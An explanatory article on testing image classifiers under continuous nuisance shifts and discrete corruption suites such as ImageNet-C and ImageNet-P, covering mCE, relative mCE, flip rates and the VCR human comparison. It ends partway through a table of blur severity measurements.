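# Testing image classifiers on continuous nuisance shifts and on discrete corruption suites

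## What is a nuisance shift, and in what sense can it be continuous?

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on image classification uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. The classifier computes a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is its top-1 prediction. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that prediction matches the label. Top-1 accuracy on unaltered images is called clean accuracy.

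Training and test photographs usually come from the same source, so clean accuracy measures performance on images like the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing measures how far accuracy falls on images unlike the training data. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) sorted photographs of ten kinds of object by what was unusual about them. A ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 85.2% of their ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy dropped by 16.0% when the weather was unusual and by 6.5% when the surroundings were unusual.

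A nuisance is a property of an image that can change without changing the correct label. In a photograph of a husky in a garden, snow is a nuisance because the correct label remains "husky" as the snow increases from a few flakes to a white lawn to a drift covering the dog's legs. Of two classifiers that label the snow-free photograph correctly, one may fail at the first dusting and the other only under heavy cover. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) starts from this example. The benchmark consists of images from a text-to-image generator, with weather and style effects that grow gradually, and one of its purposes is to find the point at which a classifier fails.

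### A shift as a family of images

Write x for a clean photograph, c for its label, and x(s) for the same picture with the nuisance at severity s, so that x(0) = x. A nuisance shift is the whole family of images x(s), from s = 0 up to some maximum S, all with the correct label c. For a classifier f and N test photographs, the accuracy curve is

A(s) = (number of photographs i with f(xᵢ(s)) = cᵢ) / N.

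Its starting height A(0) is the clean accuracy, and A(0) − A(s) is the accuracy drop at severity s.

The curve describes a set of photographs. For a single photograph, Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point as the smallest severity at which the classifier gets the label wrong:

s* = min { s : f(x(s)) ≠ c }.

A photograph that the classifier mislabels at s = 0 has a failure point of 0, and one that it labels correctly up to S has no failure point in the tested range. A test can sample only finitely many values of s, so it locates the failure point only to within one step. If the classifier labels the husky correctly at 1.0 and incorrectly at 1.5, the first error is above 1.0 and no higher than 1.5, provided that there was no error between earlier samples.

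A classifier may also recover as the shift increases, misclassifying an image at 1.5 and classifying it correctly again at 2.0. The image's failure point stays at 1.5 even though the image counts as a success in A(2.0), so the failure points do not in general determine the curve.

### What the severity number measures

Measuring s requires a choice of unit. A camera angle has degrees and a Gaussian blur has a width in pixels, but snowfall in a picture has no obvious unit, so whoever builds the test has to invent a scale. The number on that scale is the nominal severity. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out that such numbers only express an order within one implementation. Level 3 of a blur and level 3 of a noise may distort an image by very different amounts. Even when they applied two functions with the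 same name, "Gaussian Blur", to the same picture, one from a robustness benchmark and one from research on image quality, the five levels did not match.

Their remedy keeps the levels unchanged and reports a measured severity beside them. Severity is the average difference between clean and degraded images, measured separately by pixel values (PSNR), local structure (SSIM) and features from a trained network (LPIPS). For functions in the style of ImageNet-C, the best-known suite of preset corruptions, the levels were unevenly spaced. For some degradations, the metrics did not even change steadily from one level to the next.

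Some conclusions depend on the choice of scale. Replacing s with another scale that increases with it moves every failure point, but doesn't change which of two classifiers fails first on the husky. The steepness and average height of the accuracy curve do change, because the new scale stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others. A claim that accuracy "collapses" at a certain severity therefore depends partly on the scale.

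### The object must stay recognisable

For a test to be valid, a person who knows the classes should still be able to name the object from the shifted image. It isn't enough for the label to remain true. A husky under a metre of snow is still a husky, but nobody could tell from the picture, so an error on that picture is no evidence of a weakness in the classifier. This requirement limits how large s can be, and the limit differs from photograph to photograph, since a small dog disappears at a lower s than a large one.

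Researchers have set the maximum corruption strength in different ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C with five strengths for each corruption, ranging, in their words, from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, omits the fifth strength because it often hides the target object. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, increased corruption until no visual information remained. They could do so because they also tested 7,718 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. This let them compare the classifier's error rate with the human error rate even at strengths where people also fail.

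As the snow effect grows, an image generator may also redraw the dog as something else. The label of such an out-of-class image is false, so a classifier's correct prediction counts as an error. Dünkel and colleagues found significantly lower accuracies when they left these images in.

### Which nuisance changes, and in how many steps

Writers often set "discrete" suites such as ImageNet-C against "continuous" tests as if the two words named a single difference. Two differences are usually involved. One concerns what changes. A corruption is the work of an image-processing function on a finished photograph, whereas a scene-level shift alters what is in front of the camera or how the camera records it. The other concerns how finely the test samples the change. The two can vary independently:

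| | A few preset levels | Small steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Corruption** | Gaussian blur at five strengths | Gaussian blur at many strengths drawn at random |
| **Scene-level shift** | Photographs tagged simply "snow" | A rendered object seen from a camera that circles it |

The two cells in the top row differ little, as blur shows. In yamle, a Python library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C functions, the five levels of Gaussian blur for full-sized images are widths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 pixels. A width of 2.5 would work just as well. Shen and colleagues use the same kind of function but draw such parameters at random from a whole range. Most ImageNet-C corruptions have parameters like this, which their designers happened to sample at five values.

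A few corruptions are harder to make continuous. The quality setting of JPEG compression is a whole number. Snow depends on seven settings, six of which change between levels, and not always in the same direction. For example, the enlargement of the flakes goes from 3 to 2, then up to 4 and 4.5, then down to 2.5. Anyone who wanted a level of 3.5 would first have to decide how the settings should change between levels 3 and 4. The snow in ImageNet-C is also a corruption in the sense used here, because the function whitens the photograph and draws streaks across it without regard to where the subject or the ground is.

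The lower row shows real snow. In *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, He, Shen and Cui (2019) built the NICO dataset by searching Google and Bing images for an object joined to a context, such as "cat on snow", and screening the results by hand. It has 19 classes, 188 contexts and nearly 25,000 images. In the subset used in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021), "on snow" is one of ten contexts for dogs. The tag is either present or absent, so it doesn't distinguish a thin crust of snow from a deep drift. He, Shen and Cui also offer a way to adjust the degree of shift by changing the proportions of the contexts in the training and test sets. These proportions can take many values too, but they describe the dataset as a whole, and changing them doesn't change the amount of snow in any individual image.

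A program can place the virtual camera at any angle around a rendered object, and a small step can reveal a side of the dog that was hidden before. The camera's angle along an orbit is continuous, but it does not measure severity, because a camera at 350 degrees is closer to its starting position than one at 90. To define a failure point, the tester has to order the views, for instance by angular distance from a usual view.

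Fine sampling predates the current interest in continuous shifts. Alongside ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames. One type of sequence tilts the picture in small steps to imitate a change of viewpoint. It belongs in the upper row of the table because it starts from a photograph and so cannot show the far side of an object.

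The shifts in CNS-Bench are continuous in the generator but discrete in the released images. Dünkel and colleagues released images at six fixed scales, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, with 32,028 images at each. They also published the generator's scale control, which others can set to any value. Somebody who only downloads the images has a scene-level test with five shifted levels, the same number as in ImageNet-C. The paper's introduction describes all earlier approaches as categorical or binary, but its comparison of image sources marks corruptions and rendering as continuous. These descriptions are consistent if the first refers to the images that were published and the second to what the underlying functions can produce.

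A classifier may therefore do well on ImageNet-C and badly on a continuous test for reasons unrelated to the number of steps. Comparing tests in the same row of the table isolates the effect of sampling, and comparing tests in the same column isolates the effect of the kind of nuisance. If the tests differ in both row and column, the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Average case, worst case and adversarial perturbations

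Average-case robustness along a shift is the classifier's mean accuracy over severities from 0 to S. Worst-case robustness is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly at every severity in that range. This share cannot exceed the lowest accuracy in the range, and it can be far below it. For example, suppose four dogs are each photographed from the same four camera angles, and the classifier mislabels each dog at exactly one angle, a different one for each dog. Accuracy is 75% at every angle, so the average is also 75%, but worst-case robustness is zero because the classifier labels no dog correctly at all four angles.

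Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. For corruptions k from a set K and labelled images (x, y), it is

E over k of P( f(k(x)) = y ),

where the weight of each corruption should in principle reflect how often it occurs in the world. Shen and colleagues weight all degrees of visual change equally, but they note that other weights may suit a particular use, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

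Adversarial robustness is a worst case of another kind. There the tester looks for the pixel change δ, smaller than some budget b, that does the most damage:

minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ).

An adversarial attack searches all small combinations of pixel changes and tailors the result to one classifier. A search for the worst snow level or camera angle varies a single parameter and finds a condition that a camera could encounter. Real conditions also often change an image far more than an adversarial attack is allowed to.

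A classifier can be robust to nuisance shifts without being robust to adversarial attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed. On a small version of ImageNet-P, the training still made the network's predictions 41% less likely to change between frames.

### Where the shifted images come from

There are four common ways to get shifted images for a test. They differ in how realistic the images are, how closely the tester can control the severity of the shift, and how much work each method takes.

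| Source | Realism | Control of severity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected photographs | Real scenes, with other differences mixed in | Usually a tag without a level | Search and annotation by hand |
| Corrupted photographs | Real scenes under an artificial effect | Exact | A little computation |
| Rendered scenes | Depends on the 3D models, and snow is hard to simulate | Exact, including camera position | 3D models for every class |
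| Generated images | Close to photographs, though the object may change | Adjustable, on an arbitrary scale | Heavy computation and filtering |

Collecting and annotating images is slow. Zhao and colleagues searched the web with phrases such as "car+hotdog", discarded pictures with several unusual features, and kept 2,632 images. They excluded bottles and televisions because they could not find enough examples. Annotation took about 15 minutes per image and more than 650 hours in all. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) raised the number of newly collected images to 7,983, across five nuisances.

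Even careful selection may not isolate one nuisance. Dünkel and colleagues generated images of snow, rain and fog for the same object classes and found that a ResNet-50 did better on them than on the collected photographs. They suspect that those photographs also differ in quality, size and noise. Another possible explanation is that the generated weather is milder or the generated objects are more typical of their class.

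Corruption avoids that problem because only the effect changes, and it works for any class. ImageNet-C applies 75 combinations of corruption and strength to 50,000 photographs, which makes 3.75 million test images that need no new labels. But these filters can't turn the dog around or change its shape, which is Zhao and colleagues' main objection. They are also wary of laboratory recordings and synthetic scenes, because conclusions from a limited number of objects may not carry over to the real world.

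Dünkel and colleagues rate rendering more favorably, as realistic, but criticize it for needing 3D models for every class and for having trouble with weather. In their comparison, only their own method is at once realistic, continuous and easy to extend to new classes and shifts. They are rating their own method, though, and extending it requires training controls, which took around 2,000 GPU hours for 14 shifts in 100 classes. They also acknowledge that a generator carries over biases from its training data, so an error on an image of a husky in snow may have a cause other than the snow.

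## How does ImageNet-C test a classifier, and what does its score mean?

ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions at five severities each. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied all 75 combinations to the ImageNet validation set, whose photographs are separate from the training images. They also made one extra corruption for each of the four groups of corruptions, for researchers to use while developing a method.

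| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of these corruptions imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly toward an object. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within a severity level, so each photograph gets its own fog cloud, for example.

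ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions that are new to it. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, which would make a classifier look more robust than it is. Developers may train on any other images, and may use ordinary alterations such as cropping and mirroring or other distortions such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state clearly whether they trained on the test corruptions. Readers depend on this disclosure because they can't tell from a score what was in the training data.

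### From error rates to the mCE

Write E(f, s, c) for the share of images that classifier f mislabels under corruption c at severity s. These raw error rates depend heavily on the corruption. AlexNet, a network from 2012, mislabelled 56.5% of the images with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, averaged over the five severities. To make the corruptions more comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's total error on each one by AlexNet's total error on the same one. The result is the corruption error:

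CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values:

mCE(f) = [CE(f, Gaussian noise) + … + CE(f, JPEG compression)] / 15.

Researchers usually report both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50 has a CE of 57 for brightness, so its error rate is 57% of AlexNet's 56.5% error rate, or about 32%. Its CE of 83 for impulse noise corresponds to an error rate of about 77%.

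ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but it mislabels an average of 60.8% of the corrupted images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same mCE alongside a top-1 accuracy of 39.2%. The mCE is not the percentage of images mislabelled, and it can exceed 100. A classifier that mislabelled every image would score about 129, because AlexNet labels some of the corrupted images correctly.

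### AlexNet's errors act as weights

Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes how much each corruption counts in the mean. If AlexNet's average error on a corruption, written as a fraction, is A, then one percentage point of error on that corruption adds 1/(15 × A) points to the mCE. Corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors therefore count more, so a point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise.

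The weighting can reverse a ranking. Suppose two teams start from the same classifier. Team A cuts its error on brightness by 15 points, and Team B cuts its error on impulse noise by 20 points. Team B lowers its average error more (by 1.3 points, against 1.0 for Team A), but Team A lowers its mCE more (by 1.8 points, against 1.4 for Team B).

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE becomes the plain average error. The choice of AlexNet is thus a convention, and its errors don't reflect how often each corruption occurs in practice. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, call the mCE "only one possible averaging scheme" and list it beside plain accuracy for nine classifiers, most of them trained specifically for robustness. The weighting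 can affect a ranking in principle, but both measures put these nine in the same order, except that two with slightly different mCEs tied on accuracy.

### How much of the error does the corruption add?

According to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023), a classifier whose mCE is above the baseline's is less robust than the baseline, and one whose mCE is below it is more robust. But a classifier can also achieve a lower mCE simply by making fewer mistakes on all images, clean ones included. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second score, which subtracts the clean error first. The relative corruption error is

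rCE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)],

where both sums run over the five severities and E(f, clean) is the classifier's error on the original photographs. The numerator is the error that the corruption adds for f, and the denominator is the error that it adds for AlexNet. The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

CE and relative CE can differ widely, as they do for JPEG compression. ResNet-50 mislabels about 47% of the compressed images and AlexNet 61%, which gives ResNet-50 a CE of 77. But their errors on clean images are 23.9% and 43.5%, so compression adds about 23 points of error for ResNet-50 and only 17 for AlexNet. ResNet-50's relative CE is therefore 132.

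The published results for a range of networks were as follows:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
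| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs, yet it has the better mCE. Error under corruption is the clean error plus the error that the corruption adds. For ResNet-50, the average is 23.9 + 36.9 = 60.8%. Multiplying DenseNet-121's mCE by AlexNet's average error of 78.9% gives a rough estimate of 58% for DenseNet-121, of which 25.6 points are clean error and about 32 come from the corruptions. DenseNet-121's clean error is 1.7 points higher than ResNet-50's, but the corruptions add between four and five points less, so its total error is lower.

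Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from the upper part of the table that, from AlexNet to ResNet, "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". The mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 over that period, but the relative mCE rose to about 123 for the VGG networks and came back down only to 105 for ResNet-50. Corruption added an average of 35.4 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 36.9 to ResNet-50's. In their view, ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images because it was better at classifying images in general.

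That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet labels only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it can lose at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 can lose 76.1. As a share of clean accuracy, AlexNet keeps 37% under corruption and ResNet-50 keeps 52%, which looks like a considerable improvement. A classifier can also have a low relative mCE without being useful. One that gave every image the same label would have a relative mCE of zero, because corruption wouldn't change its accuracy.

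The conclusion also applies only to networks up to ResNet. DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine features from more parts of the network, scored below 100 on the relative measure, and their larger versions did better still. DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-50 have the same clean error, 22.9%, but their mCEs differ by 1.8 points, so clean accuracy does not fully determine performance on ImageNet-C.

Because the mCE averages over 15 corruptions, it can also hide gains on some that are offset by losses on others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a denoising program on the images before ResNet-50 classified them, the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the program slightly blurred images without noise, and that this cancelled the gains on noisy ones. The same program might have looked helpful in a test with only noise.

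### One image at a time

The standard test presents each image separately, and the classifier is not allowed to learn from other images with the same corruption. Schneider and colleagues argue that this test underestimates robustness in many applications. A car in a sandstorm, for example, receives thousands of pictures of it.

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using means and variances recorded during training. Corruption shifts those signals, so the recorded values no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues recalculated the values from the corrupted images, without using labels or retraining the network. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 when they used all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity, and to 65.0 when they used batches of eight. Benz and colleagues obtained an mCE of 64.9 with 32 images.

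The adjustment improved ResNet-50's mCE by more than the gap between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, so a comparison is fair only if both classifiers had the same access to the test images. But the adjustment made the mCE slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3, for the largest network that Schneider and colleagues tested, which was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

### ImageNet-P and the stability of predictions

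ImageNet-P, the companion test to ImageNet-C, measures whether a classifier's prediction stays the same across a sequence of slightly different frames. The sequences cover ten kinds of change: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. In a translation sequence, for example, the photograph moves sideways one pixel at a time.

The main measure is the flip probability, the chance that the top-1 prediction changes from one frame to the next. For m sequences of n frames each, with xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ as frame j of sequence i, it is

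FP = [1 / (m(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾)],

where i runs from 1 to m, j runs from 2 to n, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. Frames in a noise sequence have no natural order, so there the comparison is between each noisy frame and the clean photograph. As with the mCE, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's value and average over the ten kinds, which gives the mean flip rate (mFR).

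On the scale sequences, ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6%. At that rate, the predicted label for an average photograph changes between four and five times over 30 steps, though the picture hardly changes from one frame to the next. ResNet-18's flip probabilities for other changes, calculated from its flip rates and AlexNet's flip probabilities, are about 9% for rotation, 5% for tilt and 4% for brightness. Only the two kinds of noise had higher flip probabilities than scale, about 18% for Gaussian noise and 22% for shot noise.

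The formula does not include the true label, so stability and accuracy are different properties. For example, on 30 consecutive frames of a husky, one classifier might predict "husky" for the first 15 and "wolf" for the rest, while another alternates between the two labels. Both are right half the time, but the first changes its prediction once and the second 29 times. A third classifier that labels every frame "wolf" is perfectly stable and always wrong. However, a classifier with very few errors has to be stable, because two neighbouring frames can receive different labels only if at least one of the labels is wrong.

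A better mCE does not always come with more stable predictions. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18, 88.9 against 84.7, but its predictions are more stable, with an mFR of 66.9 against 72.8. Two networks that process an image at several scales at once had mCEs of 73.6 and 73.3, better than ResNet-50's 76.7, but their predictions were not noticeably more stable.

Other comparisons depend on how one measures stability. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that batch normalisation made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions but less robust to the small changes in ImageNet-P. Its mCE improved from 88.9 to 81.6. On ImageNet-P, its mFR also improved slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1, but their second measure, which tracks how much the five most likely classes change order between frames, worsened from 78.6 to 80.5. Lower is better on all three measures.

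ImageNet-P takes much finer steps than ImageNet-C but covers a narrower range because Hendrycks and Dietterich kept every frame close to a normal photograph. The flip probability also discards where in the sequence each change occurs, so it gives neither an accuracy curve nor a failure point.

### Cheap, controlled and mostly repeatable

ImageNet-C reuses labelled photographs, so a tester only has to download the files, run the classifier and count the errors. Each photograph appears clean and at five severity levels with the same label, so a change in the prediction must come from the processing. The test does not measure error between those levels.

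The fixed files also make results repeatable. In the notes to their code, Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use the released images instead of applying the corruptions again, which would draw new random noise. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error on every corruption to six decimal places, so anyone can recompute an mCE from raw error rates.

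A classifier's score can depend heavily on whether it is tested on the released files or on freshly generated corruptions. The released images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so those with Gaussian noise also have faint compression artefacts. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of a network trained on images with Gaussian noise. At the strongest noise level, it labelled 57% of images correctly when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% on the released files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Over all five levels, training with noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points in memory but by less than 4 on the files. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) accordingly treats the two versions as separate tests.

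Scores also vary between networks with the same architecture. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that one research group's ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6, while the usual ResNet-50 baseline is 76.7. The group's training method lowered its network's mCE to 74.3, which is 6.3 points below its own starting network but only 2.4 below the usual baseline. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have also used slightly different pipelines to prepare the ImageNet-C images, and it reports the plain average error beside the mCE.

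The 2019 figures are best read as a record of the networks of that time. Among ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, scores on Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard range from the baseline of 76.7 down to 53.6 (lower is better), the latter for a network trained with two combined methods of altering the training images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports an ImageNet-C score of 31.4 for a large version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, and 29.9 for its own model of the same size. These scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from training images that resemble the test corruptions.

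Researchers still use the suite. *DINOv3* (2025) claims the best corruption robustness among the models it compares. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) borrows the five-level design to test systems that answer questions about images. Papers no longer all report the same measure, though. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 25.7 for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This is a plain average accuracy, so higher is better, and CLIP mislabelled about three quarters of the corrupted images. A reader who mistook it for an mCE would think it slightly better than an mCE of 29.9.

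## What do five severity levels miss?

ImageNet-C's mCE doesn't measure a classifier's accuracy at corruption strengths between the five levels, below the first or above the fifth. To find out how much this matters, a tester has to keep the corruptions the same and change only how their strengths are sampled. Shen and colleagues came close to this by taking nine of the ImageNet-C corruptions and drawing strengths at random from a wide range. They defined a measure called visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR).

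### Measuring the change in each image

The same setting can affect two photographs very differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make the object easier to see, but the same adjustment washes out a photograph that was already bright. Shen and colleagues therefore place each corrupted image on the severity scale by how much it has changed, regardless of the setting used.

They measure the change with visual information fidelity (VIF), an image-quality metric. VIF estimates how much information a viewer could take from the corrupted image, as a fraction of what the viewer could take from the original. The calculation splits both images into details of different sizes and models the corruption as a weakening of those details plus added noise. It also includes some noise to represent the limits of human vision. An unchanged image has a VIF of 1, and an image with no information left has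 a VIF of 0. Some processing improves an image and raises its VIF above 1, so the formula for measured severity stops at zero:

v = max(0, 1 − VIF(x, x′)),

where x is the original and x′ the corrupted image. In one example, a minimal layer of frost gives v = 0.005, and two heavier layers give 0.71 and 0.96.

The test has five steps:

1. Draw a photograph and a corruption setting at random, and apply the corruption.
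2. Calculate v, and record whether the classifier labels the corrupted image correctly.
3. After many repetitions, sort the images into 40 narrow bins by their value of v, and compute the accuracy in each bin.
4. Fit a smooth curve a(v) through these accuracies. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and can never rise.
5. Take the area under the curve, R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv.

This area is the average accuracy over all degrees of change, from none to total, weighted equally. A second version measures consistency, which is how often the classifier's prediction for a corrupted image matches its prediction for the clean one, whether or not that prediction is correct. This version needs no labels.

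Finer sampling does not require more images. Shen and colleagues used 50,000 images per corruption, compared with 250,000 in ImageNet-C, because they drew one strength for each photograph, whereas ImageNet-C applies all five severity levels to each one. Because each photograph appears at only one strength, their test set gives an accuracy curve but no failure points for individual photographs. Accuracy is also uncertain in bins with few images. With 20 images, the standard error can reach 11 percentage points, so the smoothing in step 4 matters.

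### Missing ranges matter more than missing steps

To compare the two test sets, Shen and colleagues counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. The table shows the share of bins each set covers for the nine corruptions the two sets have in common.

| Corruption | ImageNet-C (%) | VCR test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
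| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

These percentages are multiples of 1/39 even though there are 40 bins, apparently because the last bin in the published formula contains only images with v exactly equal to 1.

Random sampling did not cover the whole scale either. For shot and impulse noise, the noise grows exponentially with the setting, so evenly spread settings rarely produce faint noise. For faint noise, the fitted curve depends mostly on the clean accuracy and the smoothing.

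Five settings produce far more than five values of v, because each setting changes different photographs by different amounts. Over 50,000 photographs, the five levels of defocus blur produce values spread between about 0.2 and 0.8, with none outside that range. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images below 0.5. Its main gaps are therefore mild noise, mild blur and extreme blur, rather than severities between the five levels.

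The missing range can affect which classifier looks better. Two versions of a ResNet-50 trained with NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the newer version had the higher VCR. Two other ResNet-50s, from a project on reducing networks' reliance on texture, ranked in one order on ImageNet-C and the opposite order on VCR. Shen and colleagues attribute both results to ImageNet-C's lack of images below 0.5. The plain average on ImageNet-C also gives more weight to the degrees of change that are common in it, while VCR weights all degrees equally. The comparisons therefore reflect both range and weighting, and a suite with five better-placed levels might have produced the same rankings as VCR.

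### How far the networks fall short of people

Full coverage also lets researchers compare networks with people across the whole scale. Shen and colleagues recruited their 7,718 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected about 70,000 answers for corrupted images and 50,000 for originals. To give the networks the same task, they mapped each network's 1,000 classes onto the 16 categories the participants chose from.

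The study covered 14 corruptions: the nine in the table, uniform noise from an earlier study of human vision, and four from Albumentations, a software library for altering images. Those four are a plain blur, a median blur and two kinds of color change.

Write h(v) and m(v) for the accuracy curves of people and of a network, and H and M for the areas under them. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) subtracts the part of the human area that the network fails to reach:

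HMRI = 1 − (1/H) ∫₀¹ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv.

An HMRI of 1 means that the network does at least as well as people at every degree of change. The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) measures the opposite lead:

MRSI = (1/M) ∫₀¹ max(0, m(v) − h(v)) dv.

An MRSI of 0 means the network never does better than people. Two indices are necessary because a network may do worse than people on mild corruption but better on severe corruption, and these differences would cancel in a comparison of total areas.

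Shen and colleagues give exact figures on three corruptions for two networks: a standard ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures (SIN). Readers can also work out the human average from these figures, because H × HMRI and M × (1 − MRSI) both equal the area that lies under both curves.

| Corruption | People, average accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-50, HMRI | SIN (%) | SIN, HMRI |
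|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84 | 53 | 0.64 | 52 | 0.62 |
| Glass blur | 82 | 47 | 0.57 | 33 | 0.41 |
| Frost | 81 | 43 | 0.52 | 42 | 0.51 |

The standard ResNet-50 was between 31 and 39 points below people on average. Neither network had an MRSI above 0.015, so both were hardly ever better than people at any degree of change.

The strongest networks came closer to human performance, with the largest gaps for blur. Under Gaussian noise, none of them reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, but three were more accurate than people once v exceeded 0.85. The same three matched or beat people on consistency over the whole range of Gaussian noise. That comparison may favor the networks, because no participant saw the same photograph twice. Human consistency therefore had to be measured by comparing answers from different people, which probably lowers it.

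Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between networks and people is larger than discrete tests can detect. As further evidence, they retrained networks on about 12,000 images corrupted at randomly drawn strengths. The standard ResNet-50's HMRI rose from 0.57 to 0.77 on glass blur and from 0.52 to 0.69 on frost. But training on the test corruptions would probably help even without the wider range of strengths. Without a comparison network trained on the five ImageNet-C strengths, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from that range.

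VCR also depends on how well VIF measures change. VIF compares details at matching positions, so it suits noise and blur but not geometric changes. Moving a picture a few pixels sideways makes nothing harder to see, but its details no longer line up with the original's. Shen and colleagues therefore limit VCR to pixel-level corruptions and leave geometric ones to future metrics.

Even within those limits, corruptions with the same v can differ in difficulty for a network. Above v = 0.8, networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although people's accuracy curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise were statistically indistinguishable.

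### Equal level numbers do not mean equal change

VCR replaces the level numbers, but most tests still report them. Becker and colleagues measured how severe the corruption at each level actually is. Their benchmark tests object detection, in which a model locates and names the objects in a picture, and uses photographs from COCO, a standard dataset for that task. The severity measurements depend only on the images, not the detectors, so they are relevant to classification too, although the exact values could differ on ImageNet photographs.

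The clearest case is again the two functions named "Gaussian Blur", one from ImageNet-C and one from the distortions used by ARNIQA, a method for assessing image quality. PSNR, in decibels, compares pixel values, and LPIPS compares network features. In the table, a lower PSNR or a higher LPIPS means a larger change.

| Level | ImageNet-C, PSNR | ImageNet-C, LPIPS | ARNIQA, PSNR | ARNIQA, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
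| 1 | 27.5 | 0.171 | 50.0 | 0.000 |
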